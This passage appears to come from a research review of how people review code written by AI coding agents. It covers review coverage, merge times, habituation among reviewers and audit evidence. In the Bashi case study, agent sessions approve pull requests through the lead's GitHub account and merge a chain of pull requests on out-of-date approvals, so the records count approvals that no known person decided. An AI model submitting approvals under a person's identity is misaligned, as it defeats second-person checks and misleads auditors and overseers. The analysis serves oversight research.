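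Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of conversations about human code led to a related code change without further exchanges between people and AI, compared with 17.5% for agent code. This gap overstates any difference in how often agents act on feedback, because conversations in which the agent replied, about two thirds of those about agent code, can't count towards the 17.5%. Of the remaining third, roughly half led to a change, a slightly higher share than for human code. Later exchanges led to changes less often, so agents may still be worse at acting on feedback.

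The content of the comments differed more than their number. Requests for clarification made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human code and 17% on agent code. On agent code, 32.6% of comments suggested a change without asking a question or identifying a weakness, compared with 11.7% on human code. The lower share of questions could mean that reviewers read agent code less closely, or that they see little point in asking an agent about its reasons and tell it what to do instead.

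How an agent works affects how much of the review is visible. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand, from repositories with at least 500 stars. In 15.4% of them, the agent had revised its code after feedback or a reviewer had added commits. The share was 59% for Copilot (29 of 49) and 23% for Devin (25 of 107), but this happened in only one of Codex's 167 pull requests and one of Cursor's 33. A sample with more Copilot pull requests and fewer from Codex would make reviewers look much more demanding.

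Farrag measures whether reviewers name existing code outside the change, which is a narrower sign of engagement. Someone who points to a function in an untouched file probably knows the project. After excluding comments addressed to agents, Farrag found such references in 6.5% of 92,042 inline comments on agent pull requests. They were more common in larger repositories, and human pull requests showed a similar pattern. People who comment on agents' code therefore draw on some wider knowledge of the project, but the 6.5% figure doesn't measure how many reviewers approve without commenting.

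### Merge times and LinearB's benchmark

Agent pull requests merged faster than human ones in every month of the Carnegie Mellon data. The median time to merge for agent pull requests rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026, while the human median rose from about five hours to eight. The human median was more than ten times the agent median at the start of that period and about three times at the end. Human pull requests also slowed down, so greater caution about agents can't fully explain the agent slowdown.

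Part of the reason agent-written pull requests merge faster may be that some operators check the code before opening the pull request, and merge times don't include that work. In data from Gao and colleagues, pull requests from bot accounts took nearly as long to merge as human ones, and most of the speed advantage came from agent-written pull requests that developers opened themselves. This pattern fits that explanation, but it would also fit if those developers merged without checking.

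Private companies show a different pattern. LinearB's *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. It separates agentic pull requests, which an agent creates, from AI-assisted ones, which a developer writes with AI help and controls throughout. Three quarters of the pull requests in each group were at or below these values:

| 75th percentile | Agentic | AI-assisted | Unassisted |
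| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed lines | 293 | 408 | 157 |
| Pickup time (wait until someone starts reviewing) | 1,055 minutes | 496 minutes | 201 minutes |
| Review time (from pickup to merge) | 382 minutes | 194 minutes | 252 minutes |

Agent-written pull requests waited 5.2 times as long for a reviewer as ones that developers wrote without an agent, and then took 1.5 times as long to merge. Only 32.7% of them merged within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of the unassisted ones.

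LinearB's advertising doesn't match these numbers. On the report's download page, also called *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026), LinearB highlights that AI pull requests wait 4.6 times as long but that teams review them twice as fast once picked up. In the full report, agentic pull requests had the longest review time of the three groups, and AI-assisted ones were only 23% faster than unassisted ones. LinearB may have used another percentile or grouping for the headline, but since the calculation isn't available, the full report's figures are the better ones to use.

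Even the 23% is weak evidence of shallow reviews. LinearB's review time includes waiting for authors, tests and the merge itself, and a pull request that never merges has no review time. This matters most for agentic pull requests, since two thirds of them hadn't merged after 30 days. LinearB's *AI in software development* infers that the largest changes get the least review time, because AI-assisted pull requests rank first in size and last in review time. But those rankings compare each group's 75th percentiles for size and time, which usually come from different pull requests, so they don't establish that reviewers spent less time on the large ones. The same page cautions that all these relationships are correlational.

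LinearB's long waits and the quick merges on public GitHub are compatible. An agent's pull request that its operator merges at once lowers the median time to merge, but nobody picks it up for review, so it presumably doesn't count toward LinearB's pickup time. The populations also differ. Companies often give agents low-priority backlog tasks, according to LinearB, and no particular person may be waiting for the result. On public GitHub, the operator is frequently a maintainer who wants the change now.

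### How reviewers choose which agent pull requests to examine

Most coverage studies look at merged pull requests, but reviewers also decide which pull requests to ignore. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents did not reject changes simply because an agent had written them. They wanted a limited scope, a rationale that fits the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. When these were missing, respondents said they were more likely to postpone the review, pass it to someone else or reject the change. These are stated intentions, partly in response to hypothetical scenarios, so actual behaviour may differ.

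This kind of selection can raise review coverage among merged pull requests while people review a smaller share of what agents submit. Suppose a project receives 100 agent pull requests. It merges 40, including 35 that were reviewed, and closes the other 60 unread. Coverage of merged pull requests is 88%, but reviewers examined only 35% of the submissions. Whether that is a problem depends on the purpose of the measurement. The closed pull requests can't introduce defects, but contributors who did careful work may have received no response.

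Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, has openly adopted this approach. Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. The project now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests, and maintainers close unpromising ones much sooner than before. This surge came months after the Carnegie Mellon data end, so the 12% no-review rate of February 2026 may not describe late 2026.

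Lamb also requests changes far more often than before, including on pull requests that another maintainer has already approved, sometimes apparently because a coding agent approved them. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 before the merge. If reviewers wrote ten comments on it, the comment density would be about 8 per thousand lines by the original size and 52 by the merged size. Analysts who compare agents with people should therefore measure each pull request by its size when the reviewer first saw it.

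## Changes in the same reviewers' behaviour as they review more agent code

Reviewers may read an agent's first ten pull requests closely and approve the hundredth with little scrutiny. Detecting this change requires following the same reviewers over time, which a comparison of agent and human pull requests doesn't do.

### Comparing reviewers with their own past

Suppose one reviewer approves 60% of the agent code they look at and another approves 20%. The first may be careless, or may work on a project that gives agents only simple jobs. Comparing each person's later reviews with their earlier ones removes differences that stay constant, such as a strict temperament. The comparison can still be affected by changes between those reviews, as vendors update the agents, reviewers move to other parts of the code, and colleagues learn to write better instructions.

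A comparison group can account for some of these changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* estimated the effect of AI tools by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using them. It also followed 113 developers who never adopted the tools, to estimate how output would have changed without them. For reviewers, the closest equivalent would be to compare people who have already reviewed many agent pull requests with people who, in the same month, are just starting.

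### The rise in approvals

The main study of individual reviewers lacks such a group. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used AIDev, which has 16,895 human reviews of agents' pull requests by 2,494 people. They kept the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. These people wrote 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and compared the first half with the second, or the first tenth with the last:

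| Measure | Early | Late | Compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approvals, as a share of reviews | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| The same | 27.9% | 42.4% | Tenths |
| Requests for changes, as a share of reviews | 11.2% | 5.6% | Tenths |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | Tenths |
| Words in inline comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | Tenths |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

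The paper also gives change-request rates of 11.2% and 5.6% for the two halves, but this looks like a mistake. The rates average 8.9% across the first five tenths and 6.7% across the last five, so the rate probably fell by about two points between the halves.

The average rise in approvals is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%. But the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so a rise of 6.7 points means about half an extra approval in the second half of their reviews. For someone with 17 reviews who approves a third of the time, chance alone would produce changes with a standard deviation of about 23 points, close to the 25 points observed across all reviewers. The data therefore can't show which reviewers changed, which is a problem for the paper's suggestion that teams show reviewers their personal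 approval trends.

The selection of reviewers may also have affected the result. Someone who gave up on an agent after six bad pull requests isn't among the 400, so the sample probably over-represents people whose experience was good or improving.

### Approvals per review and per pull request

Yu and colleagues calculated the approval rate as a share of reviews, and more than half of the reviews were neither approvals nor requests for changes, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers turned down most of the code. A reviewer who approves every pull request after commenting twice has an approval rate of 33%. If they later comment only once before each approval, the rate rises to 50%. The rate can therefore rise because the code needs fewer rounds of review, or because reviewers submit their remarks together instead of one at a time. Of the 400 reviewers, 52 never approved anything, but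 some of them may merge without a formal approval or leave the verdict to a colleague.

The order of reviews creates a further problem, since approval usually comes last. Suppose Tomas reviews six agent pull requests. He comments once on each and approves it after the fix, and he always starts on the next one while he waits:

| Half | Tomas's reviews, in order | Approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Comment, comment, approve, comment, approve, comment | 2 of 6 |
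| Second | Approve, comment, approve, comment, approve, approve | 4 of 6 |

The reviewer's approval rate doubles even though he reviews the same way throughout. His median latency would probably rise too, because the second half contains more follow-up reviews, which happen longer after the pull request opened. This effect shrinks as a reviewer's history gets longer. In the study, approvals also rose from 30.0% in the third tenth to 34.2% in the eighth, so the effect probably explains only part of the increase. Counting one final verdict per pull request would avoid both problems.

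Approval rates can also miss a decline in care, because a reviewer who stops reviewing and just merges pull requests is no longer counted in the rate. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that only 24.2% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset received a formal review.

### Controls for time, size, agent and human-written code

Yu and colleagues tested whether reviewers approved more as they gained experience or whether approvals were rising for everyone over time. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the reviewer's experience and the date. The coefficient for experience averaged +0.11 and was positive for 65% of reviewers, while the coefficient for date averaged −0.007 and was positive for 46%. Yu and colleagues concluded that experience drives the increase in approvals.

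The 65% is reasonable evidence for that, but the size of the coefficients is not. If the model used the date in days, −0.007 a day adds up to −0.7 over 100 days, which would halve the odds of approval. A person's review count also always rises with the date, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two effects reliably. Even a clear effect of experience might not come from the reviewer's habits, because by the thirtieth pull request the team has also learned which tasks suit the agent.

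The size of the changes doesn't explain the rise either, since the monthly median stayed flat. But size is only one part of difficulty. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found mean acceptance rates of 82% for documentation, 66% for new features and 55% for performance improvements. Reviewers who received more documentation changes would approve more often even if the changes were no smaller.

Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor. Only the Copilot change is clearly distinguishable from zero. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, the rises for Copilot, Codex and Devin were all between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a change in the reviewers, because one agent improving would not have raised approvals of the others, but all three agents improving could also explain the pattern.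 This comparison covers 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and the researchers call it underpowered.

The last control used 6,618 human pull requests from AIDev. If reviewers had simply become more lenient, approvals of human code should have risen too. Instead they fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June and 22.2% in July, while approvals of agent code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This is the most striking result in the paper, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

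- **Old pull requests.** The human pull requests all date from January to June 2025, according to Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?* Reviews in July could therefore only concern ones that were still open, and people had presumably already approved most of the easy ones. July also had only 207 reviews, as Yu and colleagues point out.
- **Mislabelled authors.** *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* removed 1,044 pull requests, or 16%, from the same human group because bots or agents had created them.
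- **A changing mix of agents.** *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* collected Codex pull requests only from 16 May 2025, while its Devin data began in December 2024. The January and July figures for agent code therefore describe different agents.
- **Different reviewers.** The monthly figures pool everyone's reviews. Only 26 people had enough reviews of agent code in both periods for a comparison with their own past.

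### Fewer comments and longer waits

Comments fell by 22% while latency rose to 3.5 times its earlier level, so the two cannot both measure review depth. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests waited longer in the queue and that reviewers then spent less time on them. The longer wait is plausible because elapsed time is mostly waiting. The shorter review time is inferred from the drop in comments, since nobody recorded reading time.

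The drop in comments may largely repeat the rise in approvals. A reviewer who approves usually has less to write than one who submits a review with the state COMMENTED. As an extreme case, assume that approvals never carry inline comments and that every other review has 1.40 on average, early and late:

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approvals | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Other reviews | 72.1% | 57.6% |
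| Comments per review under this assumption | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Comments per review in the study | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The change in verdicts alone then accounts for nearly the whole drop. If approvals averaged 0.3 comments each, the change would still account for about two thirds of the drop.

The same problem affects the paper's main argument for habituation. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut their comments more, with a correlation of −0.556. Suppose every reviewer writes two comments when they don't approve and none when they do. A reviewer who goes from three approvals in ten reviews to five would then drop from 1.4 comments per review to 1.0. Across reviewers whose approval rates changed by different amounts, the correlation would be −1, although nobody has changed how they comment. The correlation of −0.556 isn't independent evidence of less effort. Comparing comments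 within each verdict would be a better test, because a rise in approvals couldn't explain a drop in comments on reviews that withheld approval.

Code quality can also affect both comments and verdicts. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.8% lower odds of merging for agent pull requests, but 2.7% higher odds for human ones. They suggest that heavy review of agent code may reflect how much correction it needs. If so, better code would get fewer comments and more approvals even if the reviewer were just as careful.

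Reviewers may also have moved some feedback out of inline comments, since many human comments on agent pull requests are commands to an agent. A reviewer who learns to write one top-level instruction instead of three inline comments will appear less engaged if only inline comments are counted.

### Changes in the wording of comments

Reviewers who pay less attention might also write vaguer comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) looked for this in 10,104 inline comments. It has the same first author as *Habituation at the Gate* and uses the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews. It reports that the rise in approvals "replicates", but this is not an independent replication because the data are the same.

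The researchers calculated four measures for each comment and compared averages across tenths of the reviewers' histories:

| Measure | What it captures | First tenth | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical diversity | How varied the vocabulary is | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| Shannon entropy | How evenly the comment spreads over different words, in bits per word | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| Technical specificity | Code names, file paths and line references, relative to length | 0.075 | 0.076 |
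| Constructive specificity | Share of comments with a call for action, a question or a block of code | 73.3% | 70.7% |

None of these measures showed a significant trend, and restricting the analysis to longer or medium-length comments made no difference. The average comment also stayed about 17.5 words long. This is mild evidence against declining care, since reviewers who did comment wrote much as before. But the median comment had only 11 words, which leaves little text to measure.

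The researchers then converted each comment into a sentence embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each of 342 reviewers, they averaged the embeddings of the early comments and of the late ones separately, then measured the distance between the two averages. The mean distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they randomly shuffled each reviewer's comments. Individual reviewers' comments therefore changed, but in different directions, with no clear trend across the group.

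The meaning of a reviewer's comments can drift without the reviewer becoming less careful. Someone who reviews billing code in March and search code in June will comment on different things, however closely they read. Comments also drift when a reviewer starts writing more thorough ones. The random shuffle doesn't account for changes of subject. Comments on the same pull request tend to cover the same subject and occur close together, so shuffling spreads them over both halves and makes the halves more alike. A fairer test would shuffle whole pull requests, or check whether the same people's comments on human-written code drift just as much.

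Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge whether five consecutive comments came from the early or late half of a reviewer's history. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "late" labels that are right) and recall (the share of late groups it finds), was 0.74. Always guessing "late" gives 0.71, because 55% of the groups were late:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
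| Always guessing "late" | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Classifier using embeddings | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The classifier is more accurate than guessing (66% compared with 55%), but it correctly identified only about 38% of the early groups. Even those may have been easy to identify, because two of its three inputs measure similarity to the reviewer's first five comments. The groups appear to advance one comment at a time, so up to a third of the early ones include some of those same five comments. The label "late" describes only a group's position in the sequence, and the training data had no examples of careless reviews, so the classifier can't be used to detect rubber stamps.

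Changes in approval rates helped to predict later changes in the technical specificity of reviewers' wording, but the evidence for the reverse was weak. This gives little support to the researchers' hope that wording might give an early warning of careless approvals.

### Justified trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the code deserves more trust, they may be approving more because their workload is growing, or they may have got used to approving and stopped looking closely. The last explanation, habituation, resembles a finding from older vigilance research that people became worse at detecting signals during long periods of monitoring.

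The study can't easily rule out that the reviewers' trust was justified, because it didn't measure code quality over time. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* found that acceptance of Devin's pull requests rose from about 60% to 80%, while acceptance for Codex and Copilot stayed flat. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merge rates fluctuated from quarter to quarter without a consistent trend. The reviewers' approvals rose most for Copilot, which doesn't match these results very well. But acceptance also depends on how strict reviewers are, so it is an imperfect measure of quality.

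How often developers change code after it is merged is somewhat better evidence. Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from agent and human pull requests until the end of 2025. Over the whole period, developers changed Devin's lines at about the same rate as human lines in the same repositories. Among pull requests merged from 16 May onwards, they changed Devin's lines at a 39% lower rate. This is the opposite of what you'd expect if reviewers had started letting in worse code. However, the later result rests on only 133 Devin pull requests, and developers may leave a line alone because it works or because they haven't noticed a bug in it.

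*Habituation at the Gate* argues that trust alone doesn't explain the change, because trusting reviewers would approve more but inspect as closely as before. That seems wrong, since if an agent's last 30 changes were fine, it can be reasonable to spend less time on the next one and more on riskier code. Reviewers may also have become better at using the agents. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so the reviewer can be the person who gave the agent the task. Someone who has learned to write clear assignments will get more changes worth approving.

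A heavier workload is consistent with the longer waits, but the study offers little direct support for that explanation. The correlation between latency and approval was only 0.08 and not significant. The best evidence for it comes from the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests there grew 3.1-fold and reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The measures in *Habituation at the Gate* would show a rising approval rate and fewer comments per review for such a reviewer, even though they wrote as many commented reviews as before.

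The company's reviewers also didn't review AI-written code more lightly. Pull requests with an AI label received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes didn't rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but slower damage could have gone unnoticed.

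The company study is independent of AIDev, but it doesn't replicate the result for individual reviewers because its figures cover everyone who reviewed in a given month, and that group changed as it grew. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) similarly found that code increased and human review comments per line fell in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. Comments per line fall whenever code grows faster than reviewers' capacity, so overload explains the decline at least as well as habituation does. No independent study has yet followed individual reviewers as they review more agent code. The AIDev data also end before the rise in review coverage that Agarwal and colleagues recorded up to February 2026, so reviewers may behave differently now.

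A direct test of habituation would need a second reading of the approved code. Researchers could take early and late approvals by the same reviewers, hide the dates, and have experienced developers look for problems the reviewers missed. If the reviewers missed no more problems in the late approvals than in the early ones, their extra trust was probably justified. If they missed more, comparing busy weeks with quiet ones would help show whether overload or habit was the cause.

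## Approvals and comments submitted by agents

A coding agent logged in as a developer can open, review, approve and merge pull requests, and GitHub records all of it as the developer's own activity. An analyst who follows reviewers over time has to assume that the same person is behind an account each time, and nearly every measure so far depends on that assumption.

### The 71 approvals at Bashi

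In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured how often this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds a credit-analysis platform. Its three-person engineering team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji, the technical lead, ran many parallel sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly through the lead's GitHub account. One session reviewed the other two engineers' pull requests, checked that the tests had passed, and submitted approvals through that account.

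From 3 October, every merge into the main branch needed a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. Over the next two weeks, 263 pull requests met this rule, not counting automatic dependency updates:

| Valid approval from | Merges | Who submitted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer's account | 192 (73%) | Unknown, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines |
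| Only the lead's account | 71 (27%) | An agent session, every time |

Manji searched the saved session transcripts for approval commands and matched each one to the approval that followed on GitHub. The transcripts contained a command for each of the 86 pull requests that the lead's account had approved since 28 September, and a hand check of 15 matches found no errors. This is strong evidence that agents submitted these approvals.

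Manji made some of the decisions on the 71 approvals and had a session pass them on, left others to sessions with instructions to review critically, and kept no record of which was which. Who decided on each approval is therefore unknown, so the 71 can't be treated as approvals that no person decided on. Even if the engineers made all 192 of their own decisions, the share of merges that a person approved could be anywhere from 73% to 100%, and no later analysis can narrow that range.

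The labels for who wrote the code were no more reliable. Of 723 pull requests, excluding those from dependency bots, only 229 had an explicit agent marker, such as a co-author line in a commit. Another 428 came from the lead's account without a marker. Manji could check 342 of those against the transcripts, and an agent session had opened 330 of them. A study that relied on markers would classify 32% of Bashi's pull requests as agent-authored, although agents contributed to about 90%. More than four in five of the pull requests it classified as human by default would be mislabelled.

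Bashi is one small company, and Manji directed the agents, manages the engineers and wrote the paper, so we can't use the 27% to estimate how common the practice is. But any team whose agents use people's accounts could be in the same position, and nobody could tell from its pull requests.

### How the proxies performed

On 14 October, one Bashi engineer approved eight pull requests between 17:05 and 17:15, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. A detector that flags only silent approvals would clear all eight. But the reviews total between 3,700 and 7,000 characters, which would take 18 to 35 minutes to type at an ordinary speed of 200 characters a minute.

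The engineer may have written the comments earlier, or an agent may have drafted them. One of the two engineers, whom Manji calls E1, said that review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then checks the findings and the exact text before posting it. A long, specific review used to be fairly good evidence of a person's attention because it took time to write. It is weaker evidence now, because a careless reviewer may post 800 characters drafted by an agent and a careful one with nothing to add may approve without comment.

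Approval speed can be misleading for a different reason. Bashi's repository cancelled approvals when new commits changed a pull request, which happened 106 times from 28 September, on a quarter of the pull requests:

| What changed after the approval | Cancelled approvals |
| --- | --- |
| A commit merged the latest main branch into the pull request | 29 |
| A rebase or forced push replaced the approved commit | 51 |
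| The author added new commits | 26 |

All but one of the affected pull requests got a new approval before merging. E1 said that approving again after an update that left the diff unchanged took "close to zero effort", and it shouldn't take more. Up to 80 of the 106 cases could be of this kind. Counting only the lines that are new to the reviewer prevents absurd reading rates in these cases, but after a rebase, which rewrites the branch's commits, the analyst has to compare the text of the old and new diffs to find those lines.

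Reading rates also become less meaningful when reviewers don't intend to read every line. Manji asked the engineers to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. E1 answered 3 and E2 answered 4. E1 leaves the line-by-line reading to agents and concentrates on deciding whether to block a change and checking the agents' findings against real data or repeated runs. E1 once found a test that had passed in the automatic run but failed in three of five local runs. A test that fails 60% of the time passes a single run 40% of the time, so even a slow, careful reading of the diff could have missed the problem.

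A reviewer who validates an agent's findings could approve more than 1,000 lines an hour and still find serious defects, but Manji notes that they may miss the same problems the agent missed. Similarly, in an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an automatic review mostly stayed near the lines it mentioned.

A substantive comment can also have no effect. On 16 October, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone fixed a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub has no state for conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged them without the fix. An analyst who reads the comments would rate these as good reviews, but a request for changes would have worked better.

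The change-request rate depends on a team's rules as well as its standards. The AI coding playbook for PyTorch (2026), an open-source machine-learning framework, now requires reviewers to select "Request changes" whenever the author needs to act. This will probably raise the rate even if reviewers are no stricter than before. Under the playbook, reviewers should also ask an AI agent their questions first and ask the author only what remains unresolved. If they question the agent in their own editor, the pull request would not show those questions, which are some of the best evidence of attention.

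### Matching approvals and tests to the merged revision

Platform records are better at establishing whether the exact code that someone merged had an approval and a passing test. Manji checks this for each pull request in three steps:

1. Find the pull request's last commit before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of that commit, submitted before the merge by an account other than the author's. It must be that reviewer's latest review, and it must not have the state DISMISSED.
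3. Take the latest run of the required test on that commit that started before the merge. It must have finished successfully before the merge.

Before 28 September, when Bashi's team was not yet working under the rule, 127 of 391 merges had an approval from someone other than the author. Only 105 had one for the merged revision, so skipping the second step and ignoring the revision would overstate the number of valid approvals by about a fifth. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch passed the full check.

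The check also found six merges with out-of-date approvals. These were merges into working branches, which Bashi's rule didn't cover. They came from the eight pull requests that the engineer had approved in ten minutes. The eight formed a chain, each built on the one below, and an agent merged seven of them down the chain in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the code in the next pull request, so the approval on that pull request was for an older revision. The tests on the six new revisions started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

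The last pull request contained the combined change of 1,325 lines, which the engineer had to approve again before it could enter the main branch. The engineer approved it about 34 minutes after the seventh merge. The implied reading rate is 2,300 lines an hour if the analyst counts the whole change, and close to zero if they count only lines the engineer hadn't already approved in parts. Neither figure shows whether the engineer considered how the parts worked together.

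The test evidence has gaps too. Bashi split its required test into several jobs on 7 October but kept the test's name, so a pass can mean different things before and after that date. Analysts should also check the result of the specific run rather than a summary status. One of Bashi's scripts used the summary status and recorded four merges as passing, although three had a failed run and the fourth had no run that started before the merge.

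The check can't show who made a decision or whether anyone read the code. All 71 approvals whose decision-maker is unknown passed it.

### From agents' comments to agents' approvals

Review agents on public projects usually have their own accounts, and until recently they mostly just commented. Chowdhury and colleagues compared agent-authored pull requests that had received inline comments but no verdict, according to who had written the comments:

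| | Comments only from agents | Comments only from people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 281 | 1,176 |
| Merged | 45.2% | 68.4% |
| Closed without merging | 34.9% | 21.6% |
| Still open | 19.9% | 10.0% |

The paper concludes that agents should support human reviewers rather than replace them. This comparison is weak evidence for this, though the conclusion may be right. Some of these pull requests may have received no human comments because nobody wanted them, and those would have failed whatever the agents wrote.

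The paper also cites noisy comments as a reason pull requests failed to merge. It used keywords to identify comments about substantial problems, such as crashes, security flaws or poor performance, and calculated the share of such comments in each of the 98 agent-reviewed pull requests that closed without merging. The share was 30% or less in 60% of them. But the paper didn't calculate it for the 127 that merged, so it can't show that noise was more common in the unmerged ones. Many of the pull requests had very few comments. If there is only one comment, the share must be 0% or 100%, which helps explain why it was at least 80% in another 18% of the pull requests. The data end in August 2025, and current agents may do much better.

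None of the agent-only reviews in that dataset was an approval. Since 1 September 2026, GitHub has offered approvals by its own review agent, Copilot, as a public preview. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but this assessment doesn't count towards a repository's required approvals. Administrators can also allow Copilot to submit an approval that does count. This option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's. In *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, Smith (2026) sees an opportunity in this but also a need for guardrails, measurement and accountability.

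Suppose a repository requires one approval and merges 100 pull requests, 60 with a person's approval and 40 with only Copilot's. Approval coverage is 100% under the platform's rule but 60% if only human approvals count. An analyst who removes all bot activity, as most detectors do, would find 40 merges without any approval and might wrongly conclude that people had bypassed the rule. Counting agents' approvals separately avoids this error.

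### Declared automatic approval and rubber-stamping

When a company announces that an AI system approves certain changes, and the record shows which ones, nobody is pretending that a person examined them. The system may also have examined the change thoroughly. The policy can still be a bad one, but it isn't rubber-stamping:

| Kind of approval | Account on the record | Did a person decide? | How to count it |
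| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared automatic approval | The agent's own | No | Separately, and not as independent review |
| Agent-submitted approval through a person's account | The person's | Unknown | As unknown, with a range for the total |
| Rubber stamp | The person's | Yes, with little or no examination | As superficial review, if other evidence supports it |

The last two can look identical in pull request data.

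A declared approval can involve several checks, as it does in RADAR, Meta's automatic system for low-risk diffs. As Adams and colleagues describe it, a machine-learning model first scores each diff's risk of causing harm, mainly a production incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written diffs qualify. The limit for AI-written diffs is 20%, or 50% for types of task with a good safety record. A language model then reviews the code. Its confidence that the change is safe must be at least 8 out of 10, and a single sign of risk disqualifies the diff. Some mechanical rewrites skip this step because Meta has already vetted the program that generates them.

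The diffs that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other diffs. Most of that gap could come from selection. In the paper's example, the risk score flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause 40% of the incidents, so the flagged group's incident rate would be 13.5 times as high, whatever the review method. The results are good evidence that Meta can identify safe changes, but they don't show that automatic review works better than human review.

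PyTorch has since adopted a similar system. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer can now approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Sonar describe comparable schemes in which people still review risky changes. In its plan from May, PyTorch limited such approvals to pull requests from maintainers who already have approval rights on the files, and said the aim was to remove friction from easy reviews without relaxing the project's standard. Under the playbook, people are also expected to read every line of AI code they submit. An approval can therefore combine a trusted author's reading with an AI check, which may be enough to find defects but doesn't provide control by a second person.

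Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* defends merging pull requests without human review by separating two purposes of review. Alignment means agreeing on what to build and how, while verification means confirming that it works. Vercel, which hosts websites, argues that most changes in a mature codebase need only verification, and that AI does this well. If so, a low rate of human review could be reasonable in a mature codebase but a bad sign in a new project whose design is still open.

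Automatic approval also changes a team's other metrics. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that merge time at Customer.io, a messaging company, fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. As at Meta, the drop doesn't mean that people review faster.

Figures that cover only human reviewers can mislead too. Suppose people give 100 approvals, 60 of them silent, and an AI system then takes over 40 easy changes, 36 of which people would have approved silently. The human silent approval rate falls from 60% to 40% (24 of 60), so people appear more diligent even though they review the remaining changes exactly as before.

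### Approvals as audit evidence

Bashi cared about its records because it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which outside auditors examine how a company protects its customers' data. Under the standard, companies should authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way. They don't need a second person to review each change, but Bashi chose to offer approvals by someone other than the author as its evidence. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, where an auditor would probably examine them. Manji expects an auditor to read the approvals as the lead's own and thinks Bashi should disclose how agents submitted them. No auditor has yet assessed this evidence.

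Agent approvals can also be openly declared, as they are at Intercom, a customer-service software company. In *AI is approving our pull requests*, Intercom says that agents drive more than 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and that AI approves more than 19% with no human reviewer. Intercom labels and logs each of these approvals, and it consulted its auditors before expanding the system. It argues that an auditor sees the same evidence whether a person or AI approved the change.

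That is true of test results and merge times, but not of a control that requires a second person's judgement, where the approver's identity is the evidence. Intercom's records are still more useful to an auditor than Bashi's, because Intercom discloses that no person approved the change and the auditor can judge whether that is acceptable.

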